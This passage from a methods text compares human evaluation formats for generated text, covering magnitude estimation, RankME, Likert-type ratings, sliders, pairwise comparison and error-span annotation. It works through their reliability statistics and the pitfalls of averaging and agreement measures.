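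*A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments* (Keller, 2003) describes the underlying analogy, that people can supposedly estimate acceptability just as they estimate brightness and loudness. But no instrument can check their estimates of acceptability the way a sound meter can check their estimates of loudness. Bard and her colleagues proposed cross-modality matching instead. People judge the same sentences twice, for example with numbers and by drawing lines of different lengths, and the researcher checks whether the two sets of answers correspond. A good match shows that people respond consistently, but not that a sentence given twice the number is twice as acceptable.

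### The procedure, with three texts

Judges usually practise by estimating line lengths first, because these have correct answers. In *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018) gave a reference line the number 100 and let people continue only when their estimate for each new line was within 30 of the correct number.

In magnitude estimation, some researchers assign a number to the reference text, while others let each judge pick the number. The judge then gives each text any positive number. Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, recommend a reference of middling quality. If the reference is excellent and has the number 100, nearly every score falls between 0 and 100, and if it is very poor, nearly every score is above 100.

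Ines has already given text A 150 and text B 50, against a reference of 100. Suppose she loves a third story, text C, and gives it 400. The researcher divides each of her answers by the reference number and takes the logarithm, then converts her logarithms to z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

| | Text B | Text A | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's number | 50 | 150 | 400 |
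| Divided by 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | −1 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Z-score | −1.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

With base 2, each unit is a doubling. Other bases are more common in practice, and the choice makes no difference to the z-scores.

On a logarithmic scale, "twice as good" and "half as good" are equally far from the reference, in opposite directions. If the reference text has a score of 100, and Ines gives another text 200 while Tomas gives it 50, the ordinary average is 125, which puts that text above the reference. Dividing each score by 100 and taking base-2 logarithms gives 1 and −1, which average to 0 and put the text level with the reference. Logarithms also keep one very large score from dominating an average.

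Normalising removes differences in how widely judges spread their numbers. Suppose Tomas is more cautious than Ines and gives the three texts 70, 120 and 200. His z-scores are −1.01, 0.02 and 0.99, almost the same as hers. Normalising works only if the judges see comparable mixes of texts. If Ines rated only system X and Tomas only system Y, both systems would get an average of zero.

Normalising also discards much of the information the judge was asked for. Ines rated C four times as good as the reference, but the z-score shows only that her score for C was about one standard deviation above her average.

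Researchers disagree about whether to take logarithms of the answers. Schütze and Sprouse object that this distorts the gaps between answers and suits only data with a particular skewed shape, which they say acceptability judgments never have. They would normalise the raw numbers instead. Normalising Ines's numbers gives −0.83 for B, −0.28 for A and 1.11 for C, which moves A from about halfway between B and C to much nearer B. Langsford and colleagues tried several treatments on their own data and found that the scores were meaningful only if something restrained the extreme answers. The size of the gap between two texts therefore depends partly on how the researcher transforms the judge's answers.

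### What the extra numbers offer

Magnitude estimation has no maximum score, which helps more when more of the texts are good. It also lets Ines separate two stories that would both get a 4 on a Likert scale, and say whether the gap between them is small or large. Bard and her colleagues argued that coarser scales lose information judges could supply.

Weskott and Fanselow (2011), in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, reply that averaging produces fine gradations. A single yes-or-no answer has two possible values, but the average of four has five. By the same reasoning, the average of four ratings on a seven-point scale can take 25 values. This weakens the case for letting raters choose their own numbers when a researcher needs only the average for each system, but weakens it less when the individual judgments matter.

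Judges also reuse a small set of mostly whole numbers, often multiples of five or ten, according to Schütze and Sprouse. A judge who uses only 50, 80, 100, 120, 150 and 200 has in effect made a six-point scale, though she chose the points herself and can add another when she needs it.

### RankME

The best-known argument for magnitude estimation in language generation comes from Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*. They took the first 100 outputs from each of three systems, Slug2Slug, TGen and Sheffield NLP, which turned lists of facts about restaurants into short descriptions. All three were neural networks of a kind that large language models have since replaced. Three crowdworkers judged each output in each of three formats:

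- a six-point Likert-type rating of one text at a time
- plain magnitude estimation, one text at a time against a reference
- RankME, their own format, in which the judge sees the outputs of all the systems together and gives each a magnitude

The criteria were naturalness (could a native speaker have written the text?), informativeness (does it include all the useful facts?) and overall quality. Workers judged the criteria either together in one task or in a separate task for each. In the separate naturalness task, they did not see the list of facts. Each cell below gives the ICC for criteria judged together, then separately.

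| Criterion | Likert-type | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.07 → 0.12 | −0.03 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.02 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.59 → 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.82 |

RankME had the highest ICC on every criterion when workers judged the criteria separately. When they judged them together, magnitude estimation had no consistent advantage, and Likert-type ratings did best on informativeness. Separating the criteria changed some ICCs more than switching formats did. For overall quality, it raised the ICC of Likert-type ratings by 0.39, while switching from Likert-type ratings to RankME, with criteria still judged separately, raised the ICC by 0.27.

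Rating each criterion separately also helped judges tell the criteria apart. With Likert-type ratings, naturalness and quality correlated at 0.54 when judges rated them together and at −0.01 when they rated them separately. With RankME, the correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.04. These near-zero correlations are odd, because the definition of overall quality included fluency. Informativeness and quality still correlated at 0.74 with RankME, and Novikova and colleagues suspect this is because judges saw the list of facts for both. Judges who could see the facts apparently rated quality mainly by checking the text against them. The separate setup also hid the facts from judges rating naturalness, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from asking one question at a time.

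Informativeness turned out to combine two qualities. Workers ticked boxes for missing facts and for added ones. TGen ranked first on missing information and Slug2Slug on added information, a difference that a single informativeness score would not show.

### Which ingredient helped?

The three formats cover three of the four possible combinations of scale and display:

| | One text at a time | Texts side by side |
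|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Likert-type rating | Not tested |
| Free numbers | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |

For naturalness, the ICC rises by 0.15 from Likert-type ratings to plain magnitude estimation, and by another 0.15 from plain magnitude estimation to RankME. The second increase isolates the effect of showing the texts side by side fairly well. The first is harder to interpret, because plain magnitude estimation adds a reference text and also lets raters choose their own numbers. No condition combined a six-point scale with side-by-side texts, so we can't tell whether that would have done just as well as RankME.

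The ICCs are also less certain than they look. Novikova and colleagues describe the improvements as significant, but the p-values they report are for individual ICCs, not for the differences between formats. They don't say whether the ICCs measure the reliability of one worker's ratings or of the average of three workers' ratings. If they used the average, the naturalness ICCs of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.42 correspond to about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.19 for a single worker.

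Formats with higher ICCs did not always separate the systems better. Plain magnitude estimation put all three systems in a clear order on informativeness, and RankME did so on quality, while Likert-type ratings never did. But on naturalness, neither magnitude format showed any significant difference, whereas Likert-type ratings placed TGen below the other two. The experiment had no independent measure of naturalness, so it could not establish which result was right.

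Novikova and colleagues also converted the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties and ran TrueSkill, a ranking algorithm for video games, on them. The rankings were the same on all three criteria. They consider this promising for evaluations with many systems, because TrueSkill needs only a sample of the comparisons. It also means that the sizes of the scores, the reason for collecting magnitudes, did not affect the ranking of these three systems.

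### Forty judges and a chatbot

In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) compared four evaluation formats on open-ended conversation. They trained three models on Reddit discussions and had crowdworkers, 40 per format, judge the models' replies in 50 conversations for readability and coherence. The first group used a six-point Likert-type rating. The second gave magnitudes from 0 to 999 relative to a human reply fixed at 100, although zero does not belong on such a scale because it has no logarithm. The third did the same, but automatic metrics set a different reference number for each reply. The fourth ranked the three replies from best to worst, a version of best-worst scaling.

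The published ICCs run from 0.75 to 0.95, far above most in *RankME*. Santhanam and Shaikh don't state whether the figures describe single judges or averages, but their other results point to averages. When they split each group into slower and faster workers, both halves had lower ICCs than the whole group, in every format and on both criteria. Single-judge reliability has no reason to fall in both halves, while the reliability of an average does fall when there are fewer judges. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for one judge gives

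R = r / (k − (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of the average and k is the number of judges. For Likert-type ratings of readability, r is 0.75 and k is 40, so R is 0.75 / 10.75 = 0.07. That value predicts reliabilities of 0.53 for the 15 slower workers and 0.65 for the 25 faster ones, close to the published 0.58 and 0.61.

| | Likert-type | Magnitude, reference 100 | Magnitude, calculated reference | Best to worst |
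|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, published ICC | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Readability, one judge | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Coherence, published ICC | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coherence, one judge | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Average time in minutes | 33 | 42.8 | 43 | 32.5 |
| Correlation of readability with coherence | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The ICCs in the table measure consistency. By this conversion, a single worker's judgments are mostly noise in every format, and the published values are high because they are based on averages over 40 workers.

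The highest ICC, 0.95, is also questionable because it is the only one the published table marks as not statistically significant. The usual test statistic for the reliability of an average is F = 1 / (1 − r), where r is the ICC, which gives 20 for 0.95 and 4 for 0.75. With the same numbers of texts and judges, a larger F cannot be less significant, so either the marker or the value must be wrong. Without that result, the support for magnitude estimation is modest. On coherence, magnitude estimation with a fixed reference number had a higher ICC than Likert-type ratings (0.92 against 0.83), but with a calculated reference number it did slightly worse than Likert-type ratings.

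Likert-type ratings look worse if the ICC measures absolute agreement, which counts differences in how severely judges score. Their ICC falls to 0.59 for readability and 0.77 for coherence, while the ICCs for the other formats hardly change. In magnitude estimation, a shared reference may keep judges' scores at similar levels. But Santhanam and Shaikh describe normalising only the magnitudes, which may have removed differences in severity that remained in the ratings. Rankings cannot contain such differences, because every judge assigns the same set of ranks.

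Magnitude estimation took about 30% longer than Likert-type ratings, so 52 judges could give Likert-type ratings in the same total working time as 40 judges giving magnitudes. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the larger group would raise the Likert-type ICC for coherence from 0.83 to about 0.86, still below the 0.92 for magnitude estimation.

A more serious concern is that workers who used magnitude estimation tended to score readable replies high for coherence too, while Likert-type ratings of the two criteria were almost unrelated. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring bias, since a worker who starts from the same reference number for both questions may give similar answers to both. If so, some of the agreement between judges would also come from the reference number, a possibility that the same research group tested in 2020. The workers also judged both criteria in one task, which *RankME*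 suggests is a mistake.

Santhanam and Shaikh also report that workers who had never evaluated a dialogue system agreed more closely than experienced ones. Some of that difference is due to group size. In the best-to-worst format, the ICC for readability was 0.70 among 27 inexperienced workers and 0.54 among 13 experienced ones, but both values convert to 0.08 for a single worker.

### Sliders without a reference text

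If fine gradations are the main benefit of magnitude estimation, a slider (a visual analogue scale) should provide much of that benefit. Belz and Kow tested this in 2011 by having different groups judge the same weather forecasts and picture descriptions on either a seven-point scale or a slider. Each table cell gives the seven-point result, then the slider result.

| Texts and criterion | Significant differences | Kendall's W |
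|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, clarity | 24 → 25 of 55 | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| Forecasts, readability | 23 → 26 of 55 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| Pictures, adequacy | 8 → 7 of 28 | 0.60 → 0.47 |
| Pictures, fluency | 14 → 15 of 28 | 0.64 → 0.68 |

The slider found a few more differences between systems, and agreement was mostly a little lower. These effects are small compared with the variation within one format. When the same people repeated the picture task with the same slider, W for adequacy rose from 0.47 to 0.60, which erased the slider's apparent disadvantage. The systems' average scores on the two scales correlated at 0.94 to 0.96. The rankings matched less well for the forecasts, with rank correlations of 0.83 for clarity and 0.71 for readability, so systems with similar scores could swap ranks.

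Belz and Kow also found that adequacy scores from the slider and the seven-point scale were about equally good at predicting whether readers would pick the right picture. The clearest difference was that judges strongly preferred the slider, perhaps because it spared them from rounding. Belz and Kow recommend sliders on these grounds, which is reasonable given that the format does no harm. But the results give little reason to expect better data from fine gradations alone. If magnitude estimation does improve agreement, the reference text is a more likely cause than the finer scale.

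Machine translation researchers adopted continuous scales much more widely. In direct assessment, which Yvette Graham and colleagues developed from 2013, a judge sees one machine translation, typically beside a correct human one, and moves a slider to show how well it conveys the meaning. The slider's position becomes a score from 0 to 100. Researchers normalise each judge's scores, then average them for each system. WMT had adopted this format by 2017. The human translation is not given a number, so direct assessment is a visual analogue scale rather than a form of magnitude estimation. Novikova and colleagues use "direct assessment" more broadly, for any format in which judges assess one text at a time.

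### Do people judge in ratios?

Magnitude estimation assumes that judges can multiply impressions. Psychologists have tested this with two conditions. The first, commutativity, is that the order of two instructions should not matter:

twice, then three times = three times, then twice

The second, multiplicativity, is that the numbers should combine as they do in arithmetic:

twice, then three times = six times

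Suppose that for one listener "twice as loud" means 1.8 times as loud and "three times" means 2.5 times. She passes the first test, because 1.8 × 2.5 equals 2.5 × 1.8. Her answers have a consistent ratio structure, but her number words don't have their usual meanings. If "six times" means 5 times to her, she fails the second test, because 1.8 × 2.5 is 4.5, not 5.

Real listeners behave in much this way. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) had people adjust the volume of tones to follow such instructions and, according to Weskott and Fanselow, found that commutativity held but multiplicativity failed. So even when people judge loudness, the number 6 does not stand for a ratio of six.

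Jon Sprouse ran the first test on sentences in 2011, in *A Test of the Cognitive Assumptions of Magnitude Estimation*, and people failed it. This result is worse than the one for loudness because a shift in what the numbers mean cannot explain it. Schütze and Sprouse suggest the cause may be that acceptability has no true zero, which ratios require. People know what silence is, but not what zero acceptability would mean for a sentence. The same problem seems likely for stories.

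Sprouse had also found, in 2008, that changing the reference sentence affected the scores of some sentence types more than others. If the reference sentence were a true unit of measurement, changing it would scale every score by the same factor, just as switching from inches to centimetres multiplies every length by 2.54.

The answers can still be useful. Schütze and Sprouse think people may treat the task as a rating scale with no upper end, and such a scale can still put texts in order and show roughly which gaps are large. In *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, Sprouse argued that some reasons for using the method remain valid, although many of the mathematical ones do not. A researcher can therefore report that one system's stories scored higher than another's, and by how many standard deviations, but should not report that they were 1.5 times as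 good.

In Sam Featherston's "thermometer task", judges can use any number, as in magnitude estimation, but they don't judge ratios. They see two reference sentences, one worth 20 and the other 40, and score each new sentence relative to both, so a sentence halfway between them gets 30. The result is meant to be an interval scale, like Celsius. A researcher could do the same with two reference stories, one weak and one strong.

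### Are the answers more informative?

Even if the ratios are fictional, letting judges choose any number might still reveal differences that fixed categories miss. Weskott and Fanselow tested this in three experiments on German word order. German speakers can put the object before the subject, but out of context such sentences sound less natural. Students judged the same sentences in two formats, two weeks apart. The researchers calculated eta-squared, the share of the variation in scores that word order explains. Two groups gave yes-or-no judgments in the first two experiments, so there are two figures.

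| Experiment | Yes or no | Seven-point scale | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: direct object first | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 2: indirect object first | 0.91, 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 3: three word orders, analysed by sentence | – | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3: three word orders, analysed by person | – | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Weskott and Fanselow conclude that magnitude estimation is no more informative than the other formats and sometimes less so. It had the highest value in each of the first two experiments, though by a small margin and with little room for improvement. The drop to 0.54 is the striking result. Analysing by sentence averages over people, which hides differences between them that analysing by person exposes. Letting people choose their own numbers allows them to differ in more ways, and here much of the extra variation was unrelated to word order.

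A defender of magnitude estimation can answer that the researchers took logarithms but did not normalise each person's spread, so people who used a narrow range of numbers and people who used a wide one stayed on different scales. Langsford and colleagues provide a way to check how much this matters. They took 150 pairs of English sentences from linguistics articles, with one sentence in each pair that linguists had judged acceptable and one that they had not. Some people rated the sentences on a five-point scale and others used magnitude estimation. Langsford and colleagues then repeated the study with the same people and with new ones.

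| Out of 150 pairs | Five-point ratings, normalised | Magnitudes, logarithm and normalised | Magnitudes, logarithm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference found | 24 | 35 | 44 |
| Conclusion changed, same people | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Conclusion changed, new people | 17 | 21 | 28 |

Normalising helped, especially when the researchers compared results from different people, but magnitude estimation still did no better than five-point ratings. The methods tested showed no statistically significant difference in how often conclusions changed. They did differ significantly in how many pairs they failed to separate, although that test also included methods based on choosing between sentences.

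These results seem to contradict *RankME*, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Langsford and colleagues normalised their ratings, which removes much of the disagreement that a shared reference text might otherwise prevent. They also had many more judges per output than *RankME*'s three, and their participants gave magnitudes for single sentences, without seeing competing versions side by side. *RankME* got its best results with the side-by-side display, which researchers can use with any scale.

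## The case for Likert-type ratings

A comparison shows which of two texts is better, but a publisher or a chat service also needs to know whether either text is good enough to use. Suppose two weak systems attempt the lighthouse story:

Text D: "The keeper keeper lamp was the last. Night is sad for lighthouse because."

Text E: "The keeper was at the lighthouse. It was his last night and the lighthouse was a lighthouse."

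Everyone who sees the pair, including Ines and Tomas, chooses E over D. If this happens on every prompt, E's system wins 100% of its comparisons, as an excellent system would against a good one. On a five-point scale where 3 means "acceptable", Ines gives D a 1 and E a 2, so a researcher can see that neither is fit to publish. Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, make the same point about a "poor" system that easily beats a "very poor" one.

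Real systems can also rank first without producing usable output. At the 2025 WMT machine translation competition, judges scored translations from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that the best system for English to Czech averaged 90.1, while the best for English to Maasai averaged 11.5. Only the Czech translations were usable. Scores for different languages come from different judges and are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 79 points.

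To judge whether a text meets a required standard, raters using a rating scale only need a description of what counts as acceptable. Pairwise comparison can also test this by counting how often raters prefer each system's output to a text that just meets the standard, but somebody has to find or write such a text for every prompt.

### Cost, new systems and several criteria

The number of ratings needed is proportional to the number of systems. If three judges rate each text, ten systems writing on 100 prompts need 3,000 ratings, and an eleventh system adds 300. Comparing every pair of systems takes 13,500 judgments, and the eleventh system adds 3,000. Researchers can reduce the number of comparisons by sampling pairs, but judges still have to reread old texts to compare them with the new system's, and refitting the Bradley–Terry model can change every system's score.

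New ratings are comparable with old ones only if the new and old judges apply the same standard, and Vilar and colleagues doubted that they do. A researcher can check this by having the new judges rate some of the old texts. If those texts score half a point lower than before, the new judges are probably harsher.

Ratings also let a researcher set a minimum score for each criterion. If Ines gives a chat answer 5 for style and 2 for accuracy, a researcher who requires at least 4 for accuracy would reject it. Judges can compare texts on separate criteria too, as they did for Gao and colleagues, but the researcher then learns only which answer is more accurate, not whether it is accurate enough.

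### Feedback on 800 translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) found that people agreed with each other almost equally whether they scored translations or compared them. If people found comparing easier, they should have agreed more when they compared. The researchers used two neural systems of that period to translate sentences from TED talks from German into English, then picked 400 pairs of translations that had similar lengths but differed in quality according to an automatic metric. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen students compared the pairs and could state no preference. Some translations appeared twice to measure each rater's self-consistency.

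| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Between judges, all data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between judges, scores standardised | 0.28 | – |
| After dropping inconsistent judges | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| After dropping disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Self-consistency, all data | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Converting each judge's ratings to z-scores raised agreement significantly. The two rows for filtered ratings also use z-scores. Judges were more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, but the difference was not statistically significant.

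The values of 0.51 and 0.39 are weak evidence that ratings are more reliable, although a later summary, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), cites them for that claim. Kreutzer and colleagues used different cut-offs for the two formats, keeping raters with a self-consistency of at least 0.49 and comparers with at least 0.66. Only five comparers remained, so one unusual person could have changed the result considerably. When the researchers dropped disputed items instead of judges, comparison was slightly more reliable. The study is better evidence that judges agree about equally well in both formats than that ratings are more reliable.

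Kreutzer and colleagues also trained models on the judgments to predict translation quality, and tested the predictions against the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human one. The strength of the correlation was 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. But the gap was similar, 0.26 against 0.13, when they replaced the human judgments with feedback calculated from automatic scores. The advantage of ratings therefore seems to come from how the models learned from each kind of data, not from better human judgment.

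### Rating an avatar's gestures

Wolfert and Kucherenko compared the formats on short videos of a talking avatar whose gestures came from three machine-learning models. The one hundred crowdworkers who passed the attention checks each judged ten pairs of videos in both formats. They rated every video from 1 to 5 for how human-like the avatar was, and they chose the more human-like video of each pair or called the two equal.

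The average scores from the two formats had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.44, or 0.46 with ties included. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.44 means the formats put about 72% of video pairs in the same order. They agreed better about the models, with both showing the full model further ahead of one reduced version than of the other.

Comparison was more reliable, with an ICC of 0.77 for the average of 12 people, against 0.62 for ratings. Part of this gap may come from some people rating more harshly than others, because the researchers measured absolute agreement and did not standardise the ratings.

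Comparison was also faster, at about 25 seconds per page against 31 for ratings. However, a page of ratings contained two videos, so each rating took about 15.5 seconds. At those speeds, rating is cheaper once there are three systems:

| Systems | Seconds to rate all | Seconds to compare all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 25 |
| 3 | 47 | 75 |
| 4 | 62 | 150 |

Participants could play both videos at once only when comparing, which probably saved time. Readers can't do that with two stories.

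### Marking errors before scoring

Machine translation researchers have put the most work into improving ratings. They have two standard methods in which judges mark errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the error-marking method in Song and colleagues' study, a formula converts the type and severity of each error into a score. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the judge marks each error as minor or major and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. This score is still a rating of a single text, though on a much longer scale than a Likert-type rating.

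WMT used direct assessment with an added labelled scale in 2022 and 2023 before moving to ESA, according to *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025). In 2025 the organizers used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. Kocmi and colleagues expect ESA scores to be more robust than direct assessment scores because judges give them just after marking the errors. ESA is also cheaper than MQM, since judges don't have to classify each error, and the translators who did the work were not experts in error annotation.

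Error marking did not guarantee that judges agreed. Correlations between judges ranged from 0.17 for English-to-Maasai translation to 0.96 for English-to-Egyptian-Arabic. The Maasai figure may be low partly because nearly all the translations were bad, which left few differences in quality for judges to agree on.

Literary texts received the highest scores of any type, which surprised the organizers. They had selected the news, speech and social media posts for difficulty, but not the literary texts. They also suspect that judges who look for errors give high scores to translations that are correct but lose the author's voice. Text B, the dull lighthouse story, shows how this could happen, because it contains no errors to mark but Ines gave it only a 2.

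### Getting judges to use the same scale

Standardising scores sets every judge's average to zero, so the results no longer show whether all the stories were bad. A researcher who wants to know whether texts are good enough has to correct for differences in judges' standards without losing the overall level. The 2025 WMT organisers gave all judges of a language pair the same "control task", which lets researchers estimate how harsh each judge is. If Tomas averages a point below Ines on the shared texts, a researcher can add a point to his other scores and keep the original scale.

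Describing the scale points can reduce such differences in advance. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) divides the 0-to-100 scale into five bands by how much work a translation still needs. A score of 85 or more means little or no proofreading, 45 to 60 means substantial revision, and 20 or less means the text needs retranslating. A scale for stories could work the same way, with 5 meaning "publish unchanged" and 3 meaning "publish after editing".

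Judges can also practise on examples. Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend showing them poor and excellent ones before they start, and warn that standardising the ratings afterwards only partly makes up for missing training. Zouhar and colleagues used a tutorial in which professional translators marked errors in translations into English. The researchers knew exactly what the errors were.

In a small experiment, professional translators used either ordinary ESA or the version with the new descriptions, the tutorial and scores in steps of 5. The average gap between two judges' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points with ordinary ESA to 13.4 with the new version. Judges using the new version also took about 11% longer per paragraph and marked more errors. The researchers made all the changes at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

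### Ratings with several texts on screen

A larger experiment varied how many translations of the same text the judges saw on one screen, from one to four. It combined fixed scale points with side-by-side texts, which *RankME* had not done. Three translations worked best overall. Compared with one at a time, the average time per paragraph fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the gap between two judges' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. Individual judges did not become more consistent, however. When they scored the same translation twice, the gap was 9.7 points with one translation on screen and 10.5 with three.

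WMT adopted this format, contrastive ESA, for its 2026 competition and lists contrastive human evaluation among the year's largest changes (WMT, 2026). Several of the format's developers also organize WMT. Zouhar and colleagues chose the format over ranking because it keeps absolute scores, so researchers can rank systems by their average scores without a statistical model to correct for which opponents each system faced.

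Whether a translation system passes an absolute threshold can also depend on how judges see the translations. In the experiment, which covered nine systems and a human translator, the averages of all ten rose by 5 to 11 points when judges saw two translations at once instead of one. With a pass mark of 80, two of the ten would have passed when judges saw one translation at a time and six when they saw two, although the order of the ten changed little. A pass mark is therefore safest when judges use the same display and instructions throughout.

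### How many points a scale needs

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether scale length affects human reliability. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with about a week or more between scales. The items came from six collections, with tasks such as scoring chat answers and summaries, and judging how toxic a text is or how similar two sentences are in meaning. Each cell gives the published ICC for the average of 12 judges, then the value for a single judge, converted from it with the Spearman–Brown formula.

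| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.957 → 0.65 | 0.941 → 0.57 | 0.953 → 0.63 |
| Chat answers | 0.899 → 0.43 | 0.895 → 0.42 | 0.862 → 0.34 |
| Summaries | 0.930 → 0.53 | 0.943 → 0.58 | 0.963 → 0.68 |

No scale was best for every task. The shortest did best for chat answers and the longest for summaries, but each of these results comes from only 25 items. The overall figures also overstate the judges' reliability on most tasks, because pooling different tasks increases the variation between items, which raises the ICC. A single judge's reliability on the 0-to-5 scale was below 0.65 in five of the six collections.

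The students could give fractions on every scale, so a judge torn between 3 and 4 could write 3.5. The study therefore shows that the range of numbers matters little, but it does not show whether five fixed categories are enough. Belz and Kow's similar results for sliders and seven-point scales suggest that a few categories are often enough. Wolfert and Kucherenko cite a study of personality questionnaires in which scales with four or fewer options were often less precise, while more than six options brought no general improvement. The 2026 study had no pairwise condition, so it shows that a panel can rate texts reliably but does not show whether rating is more reliable than comparing.

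### May researchers average the scores?

Relabelling the categories of an ordinal scale can change which system has the higher mean, which is statisticians' main objection to averaging ratings. How unequal the steps must be for this to happen depends on the ratings. Suppose that two story generators each receive 100 ratings:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 3.30 |
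| System Y | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 3.20 |

X has the higher mean, but counting "excellent" as 6 instead of 5 raises Y's mean to 3.45 and puts it ahead.

The difference between two means is a sum over the steps of the scale. For each step, take the share of X's ratings at or above it, subtract Y's share, and multiply by the size of the step:

| Rating at or above | X | Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
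| 2 | 100% | 85% | +15 |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | +25 |
| 4 | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| 5 | 0% | 25% | −25 |

If the steps are equal, the differences add up to 10 percentage points, which is X's lead of 0.10. If the last step is twice as large as the others, −25 becomes −50 and the total becomes −15. The order flips when the last step is more than 1.4 times as large as the others. This is quite possible, especially if judges avoid the ends of a scale and give a 5 only to exceptional texts.

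Defenders of averaging reply that means usually give sound results anyway. Wolfert and Kucherenko cite a 2012 study by Mijke Rhemtulla and colleagues, which found that treating ratings as continuous can bias estimates when a scale has fewer than five categories. This offers some reassurance for five- and seven-point scales, but the relabelling problem above is separate from bias and can occur on a scale of any length. A better defence is to print the shares, as in the table, and check whether one system is ahead at every step. If it is, relabelling cannot change which system has the higher mean.

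Averaging can also hide real differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), cited by Gehrmann and colleagues, showed that treating ordinal ratings as interval data makes these differences harder for a statistical test to detect.

Ordinal regression avoids the assumption of equal steps. It treats each rating as the result of an underlying impression that has to clear a series of hurdles. In a common version,

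P(rating is j or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + b − c(j))))

where q is the quality of the system, b is the generosity of the judge and c(j) is the hurdle for category j. This is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, with a hurdle in place of an opponent. The model estimates the hurdles from the ratings, so if judges rarely give a 5, its hurdle may lie far above the one for a 4. Calling the top category 6 changes nothing, because the calculation uses only the order. The model also adjusts for harsh judges and still gives the probability that a system's next text will be acceptable.

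But this version assumes that the better system leads by the same amount, in log-odds, at every rating threshold. X and Y violate that assumption, since X leads by 1.58 for ratings of 3 or higher but Y leads by 0.20 for ratings of 4 or higher. A more flexible model can give each system its own spread as well as its own quality, but then a single number is no longer enough to determine which system is better. Y is the better choice for an editor who picks one story from a large batch, and X is the better choice for a chat service that sends every answer straight to a user.

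## Whether closer agreement means better measurement

Most recommendations of a format rest on two premises, either of which can be false. The first is that judges agree more closely in that format than in another, and the second is that closer agreement means more accurate measurement. Novikova and colleagues argue for RankME largely in this way, as do Santhanam and Shaikh for magnitude estimation.

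A finding that one format produces more agreement needs to be replicated. Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (2022), in *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, repeated Santhanam and Shaikh's 2019 comparison with new workers, about 40 per format, and did not find the earlier advantage for magnitude estimation. The ICCs for readability and coherence were 0.90 and 0.94 with Likert-type ratings, and 0.89 and 0.90 with magnitude estimation and a fixed reference number.

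Closer agreement doesn't guarantee more accurate measurement, because judges who agree may all be making the same mistake. If they disagree, though, at least some of them must be inaccurate, assuming there is one quality to measure.

### When judges share an error

Suppose that a score is the sum of the text's quality q, an error s that every judge makes about that text, and the judge's own noise u. Leaving aside differences in severity, the ICC for one judge is

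ICC = (V(q) + V(s)) / (V(q) + V(s) + V(u))

Shared error counts towards agreement just as quality does. If s is unrelated to q, the correlation between one judge's scores and quality is given by

correlation² = V(q) / (V(q) + V(s) + V(u)) = ICC × V(q) / (V(q) + V(s))

The last factor is at most 1, so the correlation with quality can't exceed the square root of the ICC. A judge with an ICC of 0.07 has a correlation of at most 0.26. Low agreement therefore implies that single judges measure quality poorly, while high agreement only raises the maximum possible correlation.

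In the example below, judges using format G all favor long texts, and length affects their scores more than quality does.

| | V(q) | V(s) | V(u) | ICC, one judge | Correlation with quality, one judge | Correlation with quality, average of very many judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Format G | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Format G has the higher ICC and the less accurate scores. Hiring more judges makes the gap wider.

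### A reference worth 100

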